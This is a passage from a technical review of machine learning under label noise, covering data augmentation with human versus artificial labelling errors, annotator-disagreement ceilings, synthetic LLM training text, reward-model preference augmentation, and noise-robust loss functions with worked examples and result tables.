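*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) also found that every method it tested, including its own, brought smaller improvements on real-world datasets than on artificial noise. It suggests that natural errors usually affect borderline images, such as a jacket that looks like a windbreaker. A model that fits these errors shifts its boundary between classes only slightly, so it loses less accuracy and has less to recover.

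This explanation does not fit CIFAR-10, where human errors harmed ordinary training more than artificial errors with the same class-to-class rates. Wei and colleagues' networks also memorised the human errors more easily, perhaps because people tend to mislabel pictures that are misleading.

Wei and colleagues trained several methods on both kinds of error, so DivideMix's results on the two can be compared directly. The artificial-noise scores below are calculated from the differences they published.

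| Training labels | Ordinary training | DivideMix | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial errors | 86.69% | 92.85% | 6.16 |
| CIFAR-10N Worst, human errors | 77.69% | 92.56% | 14.87 |
| CIFAR-100, artificial errors | 56.70% | 71.78% | 15.08 |
| CIFAR-100N, human errors | 55.50% | 71.13% | 15.63 |

DivideMix's gain on CIFAR-10 was more than twice as large with human labelling errors as with artificial ones, while on CIFAR-100 the two gains were about the same. DivideMix also relabels examples and uses two networks, so these gains do not measure the effect of augmentation alone. But they show that the gains from a method that relies heavily on augmentation need not be small when the errors are human.

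Kang and colleagues later improved on these scores by combining their three additions with the semi-supervised part of DivideMix, reaching 94.80% on the Worst labels and 74.28% on CIFAR-100N.

Errors that depend on the image can be very hard to handle. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested ten methods on PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images. When artificial errors depended on the image, most methods still did reasonably well at a 20% error rate, several declined at 50%, and all collapsed at 90%. Symmetric noise at 90% also made performance drop sharply, so the noise rate mattered as well as the type.

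### How much do baselines and pretraining explain?

Scores for ordinary training on the same human labels differ widely between papers, so a gain is hard to interpret without its baseline. On the Worst labels, Wei and colleagues report 77.69% with a ResNet-34, while *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports 61.82% with an eight-layer network. One of the loss functions in the 2026 paper raises the score by 20 points, to 81.95%, which is 13 points below Kang and colleagues' result from 2023.

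The measured gain from a single augmentation also depends on the baseline. In the results that Li and colleagues list, adding mixup at 20% noise on CIFAR-10 raised the best accuracy from 86.8% to 95.6%. In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, adding mixup to random crops raised the score only from 82.00% to 84.53%.

Pretraining is another major difference. Both groups in the Clothing1M table started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, whereas Pereira and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks from scratch. A pretrained network may already be less sensitive to small changes in position or colour, so crops and colour changes may improve it less.

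Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, measured how much the starting weights matter. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, all with crops and mirroring. Some networks started from random weights, some from ImageNet weights, and others from weights learned with SimCLR on the CIFAR images without labels. SimCLR trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures.

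| Random errors | Random weights | ImageNet weights | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.27% | 89.43% | 88.63% |
| 20% | 80.42% | 87.25% | 86.46% |
| 40% | 73.00% | 81.88% | 82.76% |
| 60% | 59.50% | 74.02% | 77.50% |
| 80% | 27.28% | 33.67% | 57.16% |

Starting from ImageNet weights added almost nine points at 40% noise, about as much as random crops added at 20% noise in Pereira and colleagues' experiments. If pretraining and augmentation provide some of the same knowledge, a pretrained network would already have much of the benefit of augmentation.

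SimCLR also uses augmentation, but without copying labels. At 80% label noise, it more than doubled accuracy compared with training from random weights. This fits the view that augmentation is a good way to learn which images belong together, even when the labels are poor.

The type of error affected the size of this gain. At about 40% noise on CIFAR-10, SimCLR pretraining added 9.8 points of accuracy with random errors and 6.0 with human ones. On CIFAR-100, it added 9.0 and 3.7 points. Szczecina and colleagues pretrained for 100 epochs with random errors and only 50 with human ones, but they found that most of the benefit came by epoch 50, so the shorter pretraining probably explains little of the difference. Without pretraining, human and random errors gave nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 (72.73% and 73.00%). Human errors may therefore limit the gain from better features even when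 they do no more damage than random errors without pretraining.

By contrast, gains can be large on the natural label errors in WebVision, a dataset of photographs from web searches. On its first 50 classes, DivideMix scored 77.32%, 12 points above the best earlier method in Li and colleagues' comparison. They mention pretrained weights for Clothing1M but not for WebVision, so large gains may be especially likely when the network starts from scratch.

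The contrast between CIFAR and Clothing1M is weak evidence that augmentation fails on natural errors in general. Much of it could come from pretraining, the choice of baseline, or errors that follow a pattern, such as the sweaters labelled "Knitwear". To separate these causes, researchers would need to train the same network with and without augmentation, with and without pretrained weights, and on natural and artificial errors at the same rates. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) introduced a benchmark suited to this, with both web label errors and artificial ones at controlled rates.

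## What happens on text, emotion and preference data?

When labels are subjective, augmentation works best if its designers know that the feature they alter does not affect the label, or if someone checks the labels of the new examples. Without either safeguard, results range from useful gains to clear losses. Small gains are also hard to measure, because disagreement between annotators limits the score any model can reach.

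### The highest score a model can reach

Suppose 70% of people would call a comment rude, and its test label comes from one person picked at random. A model does best by answering "rude", which is correct 70% of the time. If every comment in the test set divides people this way, even a perfect model scores 70%. A model that imitates the split by answering "rude" at random 70% of the time scores only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

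Disagreement also makes real gains look smaller. Suppose people split 70:30 on every comment, with the majority choosing "rude" for some comments and "not rude" for others, and each comment is labelled by one person chosen at random. A model that gives the majority's answer on 80% of comments would score about 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If augmentation raises that 80% to 90%, the score rises only to 66%, so a ten-point improvement looks like four points.

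A smaller improvement can disappear. On a test set of 500 comments, a two-point improvement corrects ten answers. Each has a 70% chance of matching the recorded label, so there is a 15% chance that five or fewer match and the better model scores no higher than the old one.

Majority votes raise the limit on measured accuracy. If 70% of people would call a comment "rude", the majority of three voters calls it "rude" 78% of the time. With five voters the figure is 84%, and with 25 it is 98%. A model that answers "rude" then appears almost perfect, but the majority labels no longer record that three people in ten disagree. A model that gives "rude" a probability of 0.99 gets the same accuracy as one that gives it 0.70, although only the second matches how people respond.

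The limit is hard to estimate for a real dataset because most datasets have only a few annotators per example. If people split 70:30 on a comment, the true minimum error is 30%. Three annotators will all agree 37% of the time, which makes the comment look unambiguous, and will split 2:1 the other 63%. The average estimate from their votes is therefore 0.63 × 1/3 = 21%.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) compared several corrections for this bias on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with about 3.4 annotators each. With the emotions in seven groups, a publicly available classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator on 38.8% of comments. Estimates of the unavoidable share of this error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A share above 100% is impossible, so the method that gave the highest estimate must have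 overestimated how much annotators disagree. The only conclusion that held under every method was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable.

Some disagreement also comes from mistakes. In Inoshita's raw data, irony looked more ambiguous than offensiveness. After an adjustment for annotators' errors, the lowest estimates of unavoidable error were almost the same, at 13.9% for irony and 13.7% for offensiveness.

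For ratings on a scale, the correlation between predictions and ratings can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between items. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates a reliability of 0.138 for one person's rating of how safe a place looks in a picture, so even a perfect model's correlation with single ratings would be about 0.37. Combining the ratings available for each picture raised this limit to 0.737.

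The limit can be high even when labels often disagree. The task in *TamilEOT* (2026) is to decide from an audio clip of a Tamil telephone call whether the speaker has finished their turn. The two labels recorded for each test clip agreed only 62.3% of the time. But one listener's check of 197 clips suggests that the final labels were 99.3% accurate where the two agreed and 93.5% where they did not, or 97.1% overall. The best model scored 86.13%, so wrong test labels explain little of its remaining error.

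### Replacing real text with synthetic text

In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether text from GPT-3.5 could replace real training data. They asked the model for 3,000 texts per label, either without examples or with a few real texts to imitate. They fine-tuned BERT on either real texts or the same number of synthetic ones, and tested it on real texts.

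Separately, 54 online workers judged which task in each pair was more objective. The table lists seven of the ten tasks, roughly from least to most subjective. The scores are macro-F1 in per cent. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all classes.

| Task | Real text | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, with examples |
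|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Spam messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony on Twitter | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcasm in news | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Using synthetic text written without examples instead of real text lowered scores by 6.0 points on news topics and 41.0 points on humour. Providing real examples narrowed the gap on most tasks. On irony, synthetic text written with examples led to scores 9.3 points higher than real text did.

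Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that synthetic data works less well on subjective tasks, but disagreement over labels cannot explain the loss on humour. BERT scored 97.0% on that task after training on real text, so the test labels must have been very predictable. More likely, the humour GPT-3.5 wrote did not resemble the real texts, since showing the model a few real examples recovered 31 points.

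Models trained on synthetic text also did worse on texts that annotators disagreed about. But the noise ceiling is lower for such texts, so models would tend to score lower on them whatever their training data.

The experiment replaced real examples, whereas augmentation adds to them. It also used a model that is now several generations old. A later replacement test used Llama 3 and Qwen models to write toxic versions of neutral sentences, as training data for systems that make toxic text polite. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, report that systems trained on this data performed up to 30% worse than those trained on human data. They attribute the gap to a lack of variety, because the language models kept reusing a small set of insults.

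### Adding synthetic text to real text

Synthetic text helps most when real examples are scarce. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which adding 100 GPT-written examples to 100 real ones improved results by 3 to 26 points. Another study in the survey found gains below 5%, and none on some tasks. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) also found that synthetic text helped most when there was little real data, and that adding more of it did not always help further.

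The effect also depends on the task. According to *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Cross-domain Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2025), synthetic data clearly improved the classification of film reviews and question types in earlier studies, but often made irony detection worse. Li, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for irony, so their exception is weak evidence that synthetic text suits irony detection.

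Stronger language models do not reliably beat simple paraphrasing. On hate-speech data, *ToxiGAN* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 were not consistently better than an older paraphrasing model or back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back. The newer models' safety training may be one reason, since a model that avoids offensive language may write examples too mild for the label "toxic".

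A fluent example can also have the wrong label. *PromptAug* (2025) used a language model to generate examples of hostile or mocking behaviour on social media. The model sometimes wrote replies to that behaviour instead, and these entered the dataset labelled as the behaviour itself. Other examples were ambiguous because readers could take the humour in two ways. *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025) found a related trade-off in grading students' written answers. Adding GPT-4o's answers to human-graded ones improved the classifier. More varied answers could help more, but they were also more likely to be irrelevant to the task.

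Checking labels after the text is written can catch such errors. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used eight language models to write comments about 34 identity groups, and several judges then labelled each comment. They built a balanced training set of 67,000 comments from the 791,000 labelled. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on this set raised its average F1 on four outside test sets from 70.7% to 78.4%.

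Some of that gain may come from training a general-purpose model for a specific task. LFTW-RoBERTa provides a fairer test of the added data because it was already a hate-speech detector. Its average over the same four test sets rose from 75.2% to 78.1%.

Researchers can also use a language model to generate extra opinions about existing texts. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) added synthetic annotations to datasets that real people had labelled. The additions improved predictions of what people find offensive or unsafe, and randomly chosen annotations helped more than ones selected to match demographic groups. Synthetic annotations did not help with judgements of healthcare conversations, which depend heavily on each annotator's experience of healthcare. A language model probably cannot reconstruct that experience from the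 text.

### Correcting the labels of paraphrases

*DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Heil and Bang, 2025) compared uncorrected and corrected paraphrases. The task was to classify English news sentences as subjective or objective, with only 821 training sentences. For each sentence, GPT-4o wrote two or six versions in the opposite style, which received the opposite label.

Some of these versions did not fit their new labels. One objective sentence said that a trend was expected to reverse within a month. GPT-4o's "subjective" version began "A promising turnaround is on the horizon", which is hardly more opinionated. GPT-4o then reviewed the sentences and rewrote those that did not match their label and style, and this one became "A glorious transformation awaits us".

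The table shows macro-F1 on the validation set for two models already adapted to emotion or sentiment. Several published averages do not match the published scores for the two classes, so the table also gives averages recalculated from those scores.

| Training data | Emotion model, published | Emotion model, recalculated | Sentiment model, published | Sentiment model, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
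| Original sentences | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Two versions added | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Two corrected versions added | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Six versions added | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Six corrected versions added | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Augmenting with uncorrected versions lowered the emotion model's score by at least nine points. Correcting them recovered part of the loss, but the model still did best without augmentation. The weaker sentiment model, however, gained from six corrected versions. Its published score of 0.75 with two corrected versions is probably an error, since the class scores were both lower, at 0.68 and 0.36.

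The corrected data came too late for the competition, so there are no test scores for it. Heil and Bang entered the emotion model trained without augmentation, and its score fell from 0.77 in validation to 0.68 on the test set. Their results support checking paraphrases before using them, but do not show that the best model needs paraphrases.

### Estimated emotion labels in small groups

People can also label their own emotions, which avoids disagreement between annotators, but researchers cannot interrupt them every few seconds for ratings. Seikavandi, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Label Augmentation for Affect Sensing in Small Collaborative Groups*, tried to fill the gaps between ratings. They used recordings of 40 people who worked in ten groups of four while sensors measured signals such as heart rate, skin response and eye movement. After each task, participants rated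 their valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control they felt) on nine-point scales. Dividing the recordings into 15-second windows gave 292 labelled and 8,221 unlabelled windows.

Seikavandi and colleagues gave unlabelled windows pseudo-labels, or labels estimated by a model. For each person, they fitted a smooth curve through the ratings from the first two tasks and used it to assign a low, middle or high class to the windows in between. In one version, a pseudo-label counted more if the person's personality resembled the rest of the group's. Another version also accounted for the curve's uncertainty.

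The same type of classifier was trained on 103 labelled windows, with or without pseudo-labels, and predicted the ratings for 65 windows from a later task. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Training labels | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.570 | 0.530 | 0.385 |
| Pseudo-labels added | 0.592 | 0.546 | 0.406 |
| Pseudo-labels weighted by personality | 0.608 | 0.535 | 0.435 |
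| Pseudo-labels weighted by personality and certainty | 0.593 | 0.544 | 0.431 |

These gains are small, and a few changed predictions could account for them in a test of only 65 windows. Personality itself probably contributed little, since similarity scores ranged only from 0.91 to 0.99 and shuffling them gave much the same results (p = 0.39). When the classifier was tested on a group it had not been trained on, no version did significantly better than training on the ratings alone. The pseudo-labels all come from the same few self-reports, so they contain no new information about how other groups feel.

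The way the team converted ratings into classes had a much larger effect. With fixed cut-offs (1 to 3 low, 4 to 6 middle, 7 to 9 high), the test set had no low-valence windows. The team instead chose cut-offs that divided the training ratings into three groups of similar size, and gave rarer classes more weight. For a small neural network without augmentation, this lowered the valence score from 0.575 to 0.405 and raised the dominance score from 0.338 to 0.495. The earlier valence test was easier because one class was missing, so the lower score does not mean that the network got worse. But both score changes are more than three times the largest gain from pseudo-labels, so researchers who changed the classes and the augmentation together could easily credit the wrong one.

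### How reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model gives each answer from a language model a score, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same question. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

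P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log σ(r_A − r_B). Suppose the model scores A one point higher than B, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is then 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Choosing B also produces a larger gradient on the scores, with magnitude 0.73 instead of 0.27, so a mistaken choice has a stronger effect on training, as with ordinary cross-entropy.

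If 70% of people prefer A to B and many people label the pair, the average loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) is 0.7, which is a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the dataset contains only one person's choice of A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and the model can become almost certain of a preference that three in ten people don't share. Ten paraphrases of the two answers, all labeled with that person's choice, have the same effect.

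### Removing a known false cue

Augmentation can still help a reward model that scores answers by the wrong features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five style features. For each feature, a language model wrote two answers to each of 100 questions. The two answers differed mainly in that feature, and three people compared each pair. On average, the reward models' preference differed from that of the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs.

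To correct this, the team took training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. This is a safe assumption for vagueness, since an answer that lost when specific should still lose when vague.

After further training on such pairs, average disagreement fell to 32.5%, but the effect varied by feature.

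| Feature added to the rejected answer | Change in disagreement with people, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The increase for lists shows the effect of penalising a feature that people like. In the original training data, annotators chose the answer with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. The reward models already favoured lists about as often as people did, so training them to penalise lists moved them away from human judgement. They already favoured flattery less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap too. With only 100 test pairs per feature, chance may account for part of both increases.

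Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained a reward model on legal advice from Reddit, then added a sentence that should not matter, "I am a woman.", to the start of an answer. The model scored the answer higher with the sentence than without it in 98.8% of cases. Adding the sentence only to the worse of two different answers lowered the model's accuracy from about 79% by up to 18 points.

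The remedy was to create three versions of every training comparison, adding randomly chosen prefixes to the two answers and keeping the original preference. A prefix then no longer predicts which answer is preferred. After this training, prefixes affected accuracy much less. Training with prefixes about race also reduced the effect of prefixes about gender, though less than training with gender prefixes did.

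Accuracy on the original comparisons stayed about the same, so the augmentation removed a false cue without making the model better at judging ordinary answers.

### New comparisons without new text

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) generate new comparisons without writing any text. Their method, LENS, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each answer. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct the embeddings. It then adds random noise to the compressed versions, converts them back into embeddings and keeps the original preference.

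Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. To test each reward model, they had it pick the best of 16 answers to each question, and a separate reward model scored the chosen answers (higher is better).

| Source of the added comparisons | None added | 2 times the data | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, ranked by another model | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
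| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Random embeddings from a bell-shaped distribution | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |

LENS gave the largest gain and took much less compute than generating new text. The two simpler methods helped little or made results worse, so the result depends on whether the changes to an embedding preserve the preference. Since LENS adds no human judgements, its gain probably comes from teaching the reward model to ignore small variations in an answer.

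No people judged the selected answers. The separate reward model came from the Skywork family, and the biased reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study were trained on Skywork's preference data. A higher score could therefore partly reflect shared biases, such as a preference for jargon. In another test, GPT-4 rather than a person compared language models trained on answers that the reward models had selected. It preferred the LENS version to the version based on new text 61% of the time.

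Tao and colleagues also prove that LENS approximately preserves the order of the two answers. The true difference in quality between the new answers is at least the original difference minus an amount that grows with the added noise and the reconstruction error. If that amount is 0.5, an original difference of 2 is large enough to preserve the order, but with a difference of 0.2 the order may reverse while the label stays the same. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover near-even comparisons, and it doesn't help if the annotator chose the worse answer.

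### Near-even comparisons

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, simulated what happens when many preferences are close to even. They generated 16,384 training comparisons from a known reward function. For between 10% and 80% of them, they replaced the probability of preferring one answer with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. They measured regret, the average reward lost by taking the answer the model ranks highest instead of the truly best one. As the share of near-even comparisons rose, regret increased and varied more from run to run.

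Their theory gives a similar result. The upper limit on regret is proportional to e^(1/(3 − 2α)), where e here is the squared error in the estimated rewards and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how clear people's preferences are. Ignoring constants, if the squared error is 0.001, the limit is 0.1 when α is 0 and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1.

The simulation resembles careless annotation more than real differences of taste. It changed the preference probabilities but not the true rewards, so some choices between a good answer and a bad one became nearly random. In contrast, when two answers really are almost equally good, choosing the worse one does little harm. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons, but this would also remove questions on which people have thought carefully and still disagree.

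When people are almost evenly split between two answers, even new judgements have to be collected in large numbers to show reliably which answer the majority prefers. If 55% of people prefer answer A, one person's choice goes against the majority 45% of the time. A majority vote among 11 people still picks the less popular answer 37% of the time.

### What separates the successes from the failures

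The clearest successes came when researchers knew which feature should not affect the answer. A sentence about the writer's gender doesn't make legal advice better or worse, and vagueness rarely improves an answer. The same method backfired with lists because people care about them. Whether a feature is irrelevant therefore depends on people's judgements, and researchers need to test that assumption before they build it into the data.

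When an alteration may change the answer, someone needs to check the new labels. This worked for the hate-speech detectors and partly for the news sentences. The checker should preferably be independent. GPT-4o both wrote and corrected Heil and Bang's sentences, so any error it made about what counts as subjective could have passed its own check. Asking several people to judge a sample of the altered examples, as Jaiswal and Mower Provost did with audio clips, would reveal both kinds of problem before training begins.

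## Can the loss function allow for wrong labels?

A loss function can allow for wrong labels if the errors are random and follow a simple pattern. Some losses give doubtful labels less influence, and others use known error rates to correct the average loss. The best of them raise accuracy by 20 points or more when the errors are artificial. The gains are usually smaller when the errors occur naturally, and none of these losses can separate mistakes from sincere minority views.

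### Losses that keep the same minimum

*Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2025) defines a loss as symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the model predicts. Such a loss is useful under symmetric noise.

Let L(k) be the loss when the recorded label is k, and let y be the correct label. With an error rate of η, the recorded label is y with probability 1 − η and each wrong class with probability η/(K − 1). The expected loss is therefore

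(1 − η)L(y) + η/(K − 1) × (the sum of L(k) over the wrong classes).

For a symmetric loss, that sum is C − L(y). Substituting it gives

(1 − ηK/(K − 1))L(y) + ηC/(K − 1).

The last term is the same for every model, so as long as the factor in front of L(y) is positive, the model with the lowest average loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest average loss on the correct ones. With ten classes and a 40% error rate, the factor is 1 − 0.4 × 10/9 = 0.556, so wrong labels shrink the differences between models to 56% of their size without changing the order. The factor reaches zero at η = (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes, where the correct label is no more common than any other.

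Mean absolute error meets the condition. For a classifier it is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. With the earlier probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, the three losses are 0.79, 0.31 and 0.90. They add up to 2, as they would for any three probabilities that sum to 1. The cross-entropy losses add up to 4.23 for these probabilities but only 3.30 if all three classes are equally likely, so cross-entropy is not symmetric.

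Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the proportions of the recorded labels, while mean absolute error is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common label. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the correct class gets the highest probability under either loss, so the theorem alone cannot explain why mean absolute error does better in practice. If 60% of people call an email rude, training with mean absolute error would teach the model to answer "rude" with complete certainty.

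### Why mean absolute error learns slowly

In practice, cross-entropy and mean absolute error differ in how strongly each label influences the model. If p is the probability the model gives the recorded label, cross-entropy pushes the model towards that label with a strength of 1 − p, while mean absolute error does so with a strength of p(1 − p). Under mean absolute error, a label therefore has little influence if the model considers it unlikely. This reduces the effect of wrong labels late in training, but it also reduces the effect of all labels at the start.

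Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, is a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. It becomes the first as q approaches 0 and the second at q = 1. Its push is p^q(1 − p). The table compares the pushes for the earlier example of a ship labelled "truck", using q = 0.7, a common setting.

| Example | p | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
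| Start of training, 10 classes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Start of training, 1,000 classes | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Later, ship labelled "ship" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Later, ship labelled "truck" | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Under mean absolute error, the wrong label produces a gradient less than a quarter the size of a correct label's, compared with almost ten times the size under cross-entropy. But training starts ten times slower with ten classes and about a thousand times slower with 1,000. Generalised cross-entropy starts faster, but it isn't exactly symmetric when q is below 1, so it loses the exact guarantee.

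### A head start for the recorded label

Staats and colleagues speed up the start of training by adding a constant, the logit bias, to the recorded class's score before converting scores to probabilities. They add it only during training. The constant is 0.5 for ten classes, 3.0 for 100 and 5.2 for 1,000, which in each case raises the initial p to about 0.15.

They tested the method on CIFAR images after redrawing a share of the labels at random. Some redrawn labels are correct by chance, so redrawing 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels makes about 36% of them wrong. The table shows final test accuracy in per cent.

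| Loss | CIFAR-10, none redrawn | CIFAR-10, 40% redrawn | CIFAR-100, none redrawn | CIFAR-100, 40% redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.30 | 65.65 | 75.88 | 46.46 |
| Mean absolute error | 84.90 | 74.08 | 6.84 | 2.54 |
| Mean absolute error with logit bias | 91.27 | 87.33 | 76.49 | 44.20 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 91.70 | 86.81 | 73.90 | 61.15 |

On CIFAR-10, the bias let mean absolute error train as fast as cross-entropy and keep most of its robustness to wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, it restored the speed but also the tendency to fit wrong labels. With 40% of labels redrawn, a smaller bias of 1.5 raised accuracy from 44.20% to 55.71%, still below generalised cross-entropy.

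The robust losses gained much less on other kinds of error. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy, generalised cross-entropy and the biased loss all scored about 85%. On WebVision, which has 1,000 classes and natural errors, generalised cross-entropy with its usual setting reached only 13.28%. Staats and colleagues calculated that q = 0.48 would let training start normally with that many classes, and this setting raised accuracy to 64.85%, 2.3 points above cross-entropy's 62.55%.

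### Correcting the loss with known error rates

If the error rates are known, a team can build them into the loss. Suppose annotators label cats and dogs with these probabilities:

| What the image shows | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In *Label Noise*, Toner and Storkey (2023) describe two ways to use such a table. One, forward correction, converts the model's prediction about the animal into a prediction about the label. If the model gives a photograph 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog, the label should be "cat" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The loss is then −log 0.78, or 0.25, if the label is "cat" and −log 0.22, or 1.51, if it is "dog". With unlimited data, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts the correct class probabilities, because only those reproduce the shares of recorded labels.

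Backward correction leaves the prediction alone and combines the losses for both labels, with weights from the inverse of the table:

- If the recorded label is "cat", the loss is 1.167L(cat) − 0.167L(dog).
- If the recorded label is "dog", the loss is 1.5L(dog) − 0.5L(cat).

For a photograph of a cat, the first case occurs 90% of the time and the second 10%. The L(dog) terms cancel, so the average is exactly L(cat). But the negative weights cause problems in training. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) leaves backward correction out of its main analysis because the loss has no lower limit and training can collapse.

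Label smoothing resembles backward correction, but it gives the loss for the other label a positive weight instead of a negative one. With two classes and 20% smoothing, the loss is 0.8L(recorded) + 0.2L(other), whereas backward correction for a 20% error rate uses weights of 1.333 and −0.333. If one class is clearly correct and 20% of labels are wrong, expected cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives that class a probability of 0.80. The minimum moves to 1 with backward correction and to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 with smoothing.

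Smoothing therefore moves the average prediction further from the truth. It helps because the loss on any single example is lowest at a prediction of 0.8, so training doesn't push the network to become certain of a wrong label. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the forward-corrected loss, which makes smoothing a cautious approximation to correction.

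### Exact error rates do not stop memorisation

Researchers have often blamed the weak results of loss correction on poor estimates of the error rates. Feng and colleagues tested this by running forward correction with the true rates. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy still peaked early and then fell to the level of training without correction.

The guarantee applies to an average over many labels, but each photograph usually has only one. The corrected loss for a photograph is lowest when the network is certain of the class most likely to produce the recorded label. Under symmetric noise, that is the recorded class.

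Forward correction weakens the push towards a wrong label but doesn't remove it. For the ship labelled "truck", with ten classes, 40% symmetric noise and a probability of 0.02 for "truck", correction reduces the push towards "truck" from 0.98 to 0.20. The push then grows to 0.43 by the time the probability reaches 0.5, and it stays positive until the network has memorised the label.

The next table gives the test accuracies, in per cent, that Feng and colleagues list. Their combined method consists of forward correction, mixup and pretraining on unlabelled images.

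| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.4 | 62.9 | 85.0 | 69.03 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 63.3 | 87.2 | 69.84 |
| Combined, whole network trained | 88.8 | 78.5 | 93.1 | 72.24 |
| Combined, only the last layer trained | 87.3 | 85.6 | 80.2 | 61.85 |
| DivideMix | 94.6 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 74.76 |

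Forward correction alone added less than a percentage point on symmetric noise and on Clothing1M. The combined method did better, but mixup alone scored 71.29% on Clothing1M, so correction and pretraining together added at most a point there. Feng and colleagues call the combined method fully competitive with methods that select trustworthy examples, but it trails DivideMix in most of these results.

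When Feng and colleagues raised the number of labels per image from one to ten, still using the true error rates, the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily and approached that of a method that discards every wrong label. Ten augmented copies of an image with one shared label would not have the same effect.

### Stopping the loss from falling too low

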